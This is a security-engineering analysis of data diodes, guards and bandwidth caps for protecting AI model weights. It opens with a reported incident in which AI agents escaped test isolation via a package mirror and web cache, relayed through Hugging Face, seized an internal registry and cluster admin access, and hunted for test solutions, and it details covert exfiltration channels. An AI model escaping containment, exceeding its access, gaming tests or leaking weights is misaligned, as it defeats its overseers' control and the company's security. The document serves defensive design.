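A diode could have stopped the agents from reaching the internet, but only if OpenAI had also removed every other outbound route. Dutta, who works in product marketing at the diode vendor OPSWAT, goes further in *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout*, claiming that a diode-based design would have blocked the breakout "at every stage". Her design places the agents in an isolated network with its own package registry, which receives approved software through an import diode.

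This would have closed the route through the mirror. With no outbound connection, the registry could not have forwarded the agents' requests, whatever flaw they found in it. A diode does not depend on finding every flaw, unlike OpenAI's repair in early July, which blocked particular flaws and failed when agents found another.

Some of OpenAI's research tasks also had a route to the internet besides the mirror, through a web cache, and in May agents used the cache to set up a relay on Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had to remove the cache from the isolated network too, along with any tasks that needed live web pages.

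A diode would not have prevented the activity inside OpenAI's network. Agents could still have left notes in the internal registry and taken control of it. In mid-July, they also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. If that cluster had been on the same side of the diode as the agents, the diode could not have protected it. OpenAI would have needed more boundaries inside the network.

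Dutta also says companies should keep sensitive originals, such as test solutions, in a protected zone and give the AI only approved copies. This is sensible for a company's own data, but the agents were searching Hugging Face for the solutions, and OpenAI could not have put a diode around another company's public service. Hugging Face could not easily have used one either, because its customers have to upload data and receive replies.

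Finally, Dutta says only inspected and approved data could leave through a diode. A filter would provide this protection, not the diode. OpenAI would also need some way to get the test results out.

So her claim is right about the escape through the mirror, if the network had no other exit, but wrong about the incident as a whole. Security experts quoted in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) said that tests of the most capable models may need a fully isolated environment. A company could build one with an air gap and have staff carry packages in on a drive. A diode becomes useful when the packages change too often for that.

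### Logs and metrics

Log messages suit an export diode in almost every respect, because they travel outward in a steady stream and the sender can continue without a reply. A nuclear plant might reasonably export its logs this way. On a network that holds model weights, however, an attacker could use the same diode to send out large amounts of stolen data.

Suppose a cluster has 1,000 servers that each produce 100 kilobytes of logs per second. The total is 100 megabytes per second, or 800 Mbit/s, which fits through an ordinary gigabit diode. Malware that replaced the logs with pieces of the weights would send out a terabyte in under three hours. It could label the pieces as error reports, which often contain long strings of meaningless characters.

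A guard would have trouble with detailed logs because their contents vary so much. Guo and Tomlinson expect AI data centers to record users' requests and the model's responses, so the logs may also contain private information. The simplest solution is to keep the logs inside and put the security team there too.

Staff outside may still need to know whether the cluster is working. Each server could send a one-byte status code from a fixed list every minute. A thousand servers would send 1.44 megabytes a day, and at that rate sending a terabyte would take about 1,900 years. The codes could pass through a guard and then a slow export diode, which would limit the rate of outgoing data and let nothing in.

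Logs from less sensitive systems can travel in the opposite direction. If the access zone sends its logs inward through an import diode, the security team can compare them with the cluster's own records. An intruder who controls the access zone could send false logs from then on, but could not use the diode to delete logs already delivered.

### Power and cooling telemetry

Readings from pumps, chillers and power supplies can safely leave through an export diode if the sensors are on a separate network that cannot reach the weights. Outside engineers can then watch for faults without being able to switch off the cooling. Guo and Tomlinson list attacks on power and cooling among the ways to shut down an AI service, but leave protecting that equipment to a separate project.

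The feed's volume would probably be similar to a plant historian's, perhaps 200 kilobytes a second. Malware on the facility network could fill the feed with other data, but it would not have access to the weights.

Servers also report temperature, power use and fan speed through their management controllers, which are processors that can control the servers. If the company connects these controllers to the facility network, malware can use the telemetry feed to send data out of the weight network. The company should keep the controllers' readings inside the weight network and install separate sensors for the power and temperature readings it needs outside.

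Even separate sensors leave a small covert channel. Malware on the AI chips could raise their power draw to signal a 1 and lower it to signal a 0, and someone outside could read the signal in the power data. At one bit per second, sending a terabyte would take about 250,000 years, but sending a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes. Exporting hourly averages instead of readings every second would make the channel much slower, but engineers would also learn of faults later.

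### Researchers' sessions

A researcher who works on a protected model from outside needs data to travel both ways. Keystrokes go in, screen images come out, and the researcher expects a response almost immediately.

Keystrokes are small and could enter through an import diode, but the screen image has to leave the cluster. If a remote display uses 5 Mbit/s, one session could leak a terabyte in 18 days, and 100 simultaneous sessions could do it in under four and a half hours. A guard could not reliably detect weights hidden in the picture.

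Starlight does not solve this, because its screen images travel inward. An AI company could use it to let researchers inside the protected building read the public web, but their keystrokes would still leave the building, and the SL5 draft prohibits any such external connection.

Researchers who need full access should therefore work inside. Others could use a text-only interface, with a shared cap on all their sessions, to ask a model questions and run approved experiments, but they could not browse its internal data freely. Text for one reader needs about 160 bits per second, 30,000 times less than the remote display.

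### Evaluation results

Evaluation results can be very small. If a test has 1,000 tasks and the model gets a whole-number score from 0 to 100 on each, all the scores fit in less than a kilobyte. A company that ran 100 such tests a day would export under 100 kilobytes a day, and exporting a terabyte at that rate would take more than 25,000 years.

A guard suits these results because it can require a fixed number of scores and reject anything outside the permitted range. The approved file can then leave through an export diode, since the sender needs no reply. A person could also compare a sample of the scores with the original records inside.

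Researchers often want the full transcripts as well, to see how a model reached its answers. At 50 kilobytes per task, the same 100 tests would produce 5 gigabytes a day. That flow could carry a terabyte of weights in 200 days. It would take 20 days to carry the smallest copy that RAND advises planning for. Researchers should read most transcripts inside and send out only short excerpts, after review and within the overall cap.

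### Checkpoints to other sites

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training so that the company can restart from it after a failure. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so training systems have to save checkpoints often. A company may also want a copy at another site in case of a fire.

The Foundation for American Innovation calls a checkpoint "a portable copy of the model". A guard cannot filter out the weights, because they are what the recipient needs. A bandwidth cap cannot help either, because an exit fast enough to send checkpoints is also fast enough for an attacker to steal the weights. At 1 Mbit/s, for example, a 10-terabyte checkpoint would take about two and a half years to send.

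An export diode would be especially unsuitable because it would let the checkpoint out and protect the sending site only from incoming attacks. The same link would be an import diode for the receiving site, so a company has to consider both ends before calling a link safe.

Routine checkpoints should stay in storage inside the protected network. Recovering from some failures may not require a checkpoint, because the surviving machines can repeat just the lost part of the calculation. Couriers can carry the occasional off-site backup on an encrypted drive, as the SL5 draft requires for large transfers. The receiving site can confirm by telephone that the drive has arrived and read out a short fingerprint of the file.

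### Gradients between sites

Training one model at several sites is much harder to fit into a one-way design, because each site needs the others' gradients before it can continue. Companies train across sites to get around the limits on power and cooling at a single site. Guo and Tomlinson mention that Microsoft connects data centers with dedicated fiber for this purpose.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used their two-machine prototype to measure how much more data training sends between machines than inference does. The machines had NVIDIA A100 chips and were connected by 100 Gbit/s Ethernet. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a smaller model of a different design. For inference, they ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions and other models to generate images and video.

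In the main comparison, training sent an average of about 1 gigabyte per second between the machines, 100,000 times as much as inference, which sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Other training runs averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. Image generation used the most bandwidth of the inference tests, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second.

The paper also estimates the traffic for a model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradients would take up about 1.34 terabytes at two bytes each, and a node would have to send and receive that amount in every training step. If each step took 10 seconds, the combined rate would be about 260 gigabytes per second. This would require eleven 100 Gbit/s diodes in each direction. The outgoing diodes could also carry a complete copy of the weights every 10 seconds, since the weights are the same size as the gradients at the same precision.

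Some training methods exchange data less often. In one experiment, two machines each trained alone for 500 steps before combining their results, which cut the total data sent between them from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. That is still enough to carry the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model six times, since they take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

The measurement software missed some possible connections, such as management networks. Its weaknesses matter less for comparing honest workloads than for detecting cheating, because the difference between training and inference was so large. The small size of the models is a more serious limitation, because a model spread over many machines would send much more data between them during inference than one that fits on a single machine. That traffic can stay inside the cluster, but the experiment does not show how much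 there would be.

With the daily courier that Thiergart and colleagues suggested, each site would complete 8,640 ten-second steps between exchanges, 17 times as many as in the experiment. It is unclear whether a large model would still train well. Until someone shows that it does, a company that wants this level of protection should train each model at one site.

### Reinforcement learning with outside tools

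In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. In many tasks, the model now uses tools. It may search the web, run a program or use a company's software. It needs each result before deciding what to do next, so a diode between the model and its tools would stop it after the first request.

The requests are short, but there are many of them. Suppose a company runs 200,000 attempts a day, with 50 requests of one kilobyte in each. The model would send out 10 gigabytes a day, enough to leak a terabyte in 100 days. Malware would also receive a reply to every request, so an attacker could direct it while it ran.

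Most of the model's tools can run inside the protected network. The company can import copies of web pages, code and documents through a diode, and run programs in sandboxes on that network. The model can then send any number of requests to these tools without using the enclave's outbound allowance. If the sandboxes are outside the enclave, as the SL5 draft prefers for AI-designed experiments, the requests still have to fit within that allowance.

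Copies must include everything the task requires. OpenAI traced some early escape attempts by its agents to training tasks that depended on files the agents could not reach. In one, an agent asked to complete a spreadsheet could not open several linked documents and tried to reach the internet through the package mirror. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them. A company that puts a diode around its training environment should remove tasks that need outside access, or let the model stop and report that the task is impossible.

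A few tasks will still need live services, such as learning to book a flight on a real website. A guard could limit requests to fixed formats and approved sites, and cap their total. The company could also train a less valuable model on these tasks outside the protected network. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, so their measurements do not show how much traffic it would need.

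### Customer inference

Inference cannot run only one way because customers need answers, but the two directions can be protected differently. Questions can enter through a fast import diode. If a question gets lost, the customer's application will detect that no answer has arrived and can resend the question.

Most of the traffic between users and the cluster may be inbound. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 20 people who worked on AI safety about their use of AI models, and estimated that the group received about 5 gigabytes of output a week and sent in roughly 20 times as much. If other users are similar, an inward-pointing diode could carry about 95 percent of the data without exposing the weights. The sample was small, though, and people who mostly ask short questions would have a different ratio.

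The answers are the harder part. Rinberg and colleagues roughly guess that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day, about the size of a frontier model, so a cap high enough for that text would let the whole model out in a day. A commenter estimated that each data center might produce 1 to 10 terabytes a day, but that models might also be 1 to 10 terabytes, so the result would be similar.

Compression helps somewhat. In tests on real chatbot conversations, Rinberg and colleagues used a small language model to compress the text to about 9 percent of its original size, which would extend the time needed to steal the weights from one day to about ten. If the original text took two bytes per token, the compressed text would take about 1.4 bits per token, more than ten times what Greenblatt hoped for.

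They also tried sending only the answers to yes-or-no questions. A weaker model outside drafts a response, asks the protected model ten questions about it, and corrects the draft using the one-bit answers. They estimate that this could extend the time to 250 days if it always worked, but on harder tests it closed only 7 to 38 percent of the gap between the two models. Customers who pay for the stronger model would often receive a worse answer.

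A guard and a cap therefore suit a site with few users, such as the one RAND proposes, better than a large public service. A company could keep its most valuable model at such a site and sell access to a weaker one from an ordinary data center.

### Recommended treatment for each flow

The volumes below come from the examples above and would differ between clusters.

| Flow | Direction | Example volume | Does the sender need a reply? | Verdict |
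|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | In | 60 TB for a training run | No, though staff may have to report missing files | Import diode, after screening |
| Code and packages | In | 2 TB for a full copy of the registry | No, if the company copies packages in advance | Import diode, after testing and signing |
| Firmware | In | Small and infrequent | No, if staff install it from inside | Import diode or read-only physical media, after testing |
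| Detailed logs | Out | 8.6 TB a day | No | Keep inside |
| Status summaries | Out | 1.4 MB a day | No | Guard, then a slow export diode |
| Power and cooling telemetry | Out | 200 kB a second | No | Export diode, if the sensors are on a separate network |
| Researchers' sessions | Both | 5 Mbit/s for each remote display | Yes, almost immediately | Keep inside; cap any text-only access |
| Evaluation scores | Out | Under 100 kB a day | No | Guard, then a slow export diode |
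| Evaluation transcripts | Out | 5 GB a day | No | Keep inside; review and cap any excerpts |
| Checkpoints to other sites | Out | 10 TB each | Only confirmation of arrival | Physical media for backups; otherwise keep inside |
| Gradients between sites | Both | 1.34 TB each way for every step | Yes, before the next step | Keep at one site; physical media if daily exchange proves workable |
| Reinforcement learning with outside tools | Both | 10 GB of requests a day | Yes, after every request | Keep tools inside; guard and cap for exceptions |
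| Customer inference | Both | 1 TB of answers a day for a large service | Yes, within seconds | Import diode for questions; guard and cap for answers, at small sites only |
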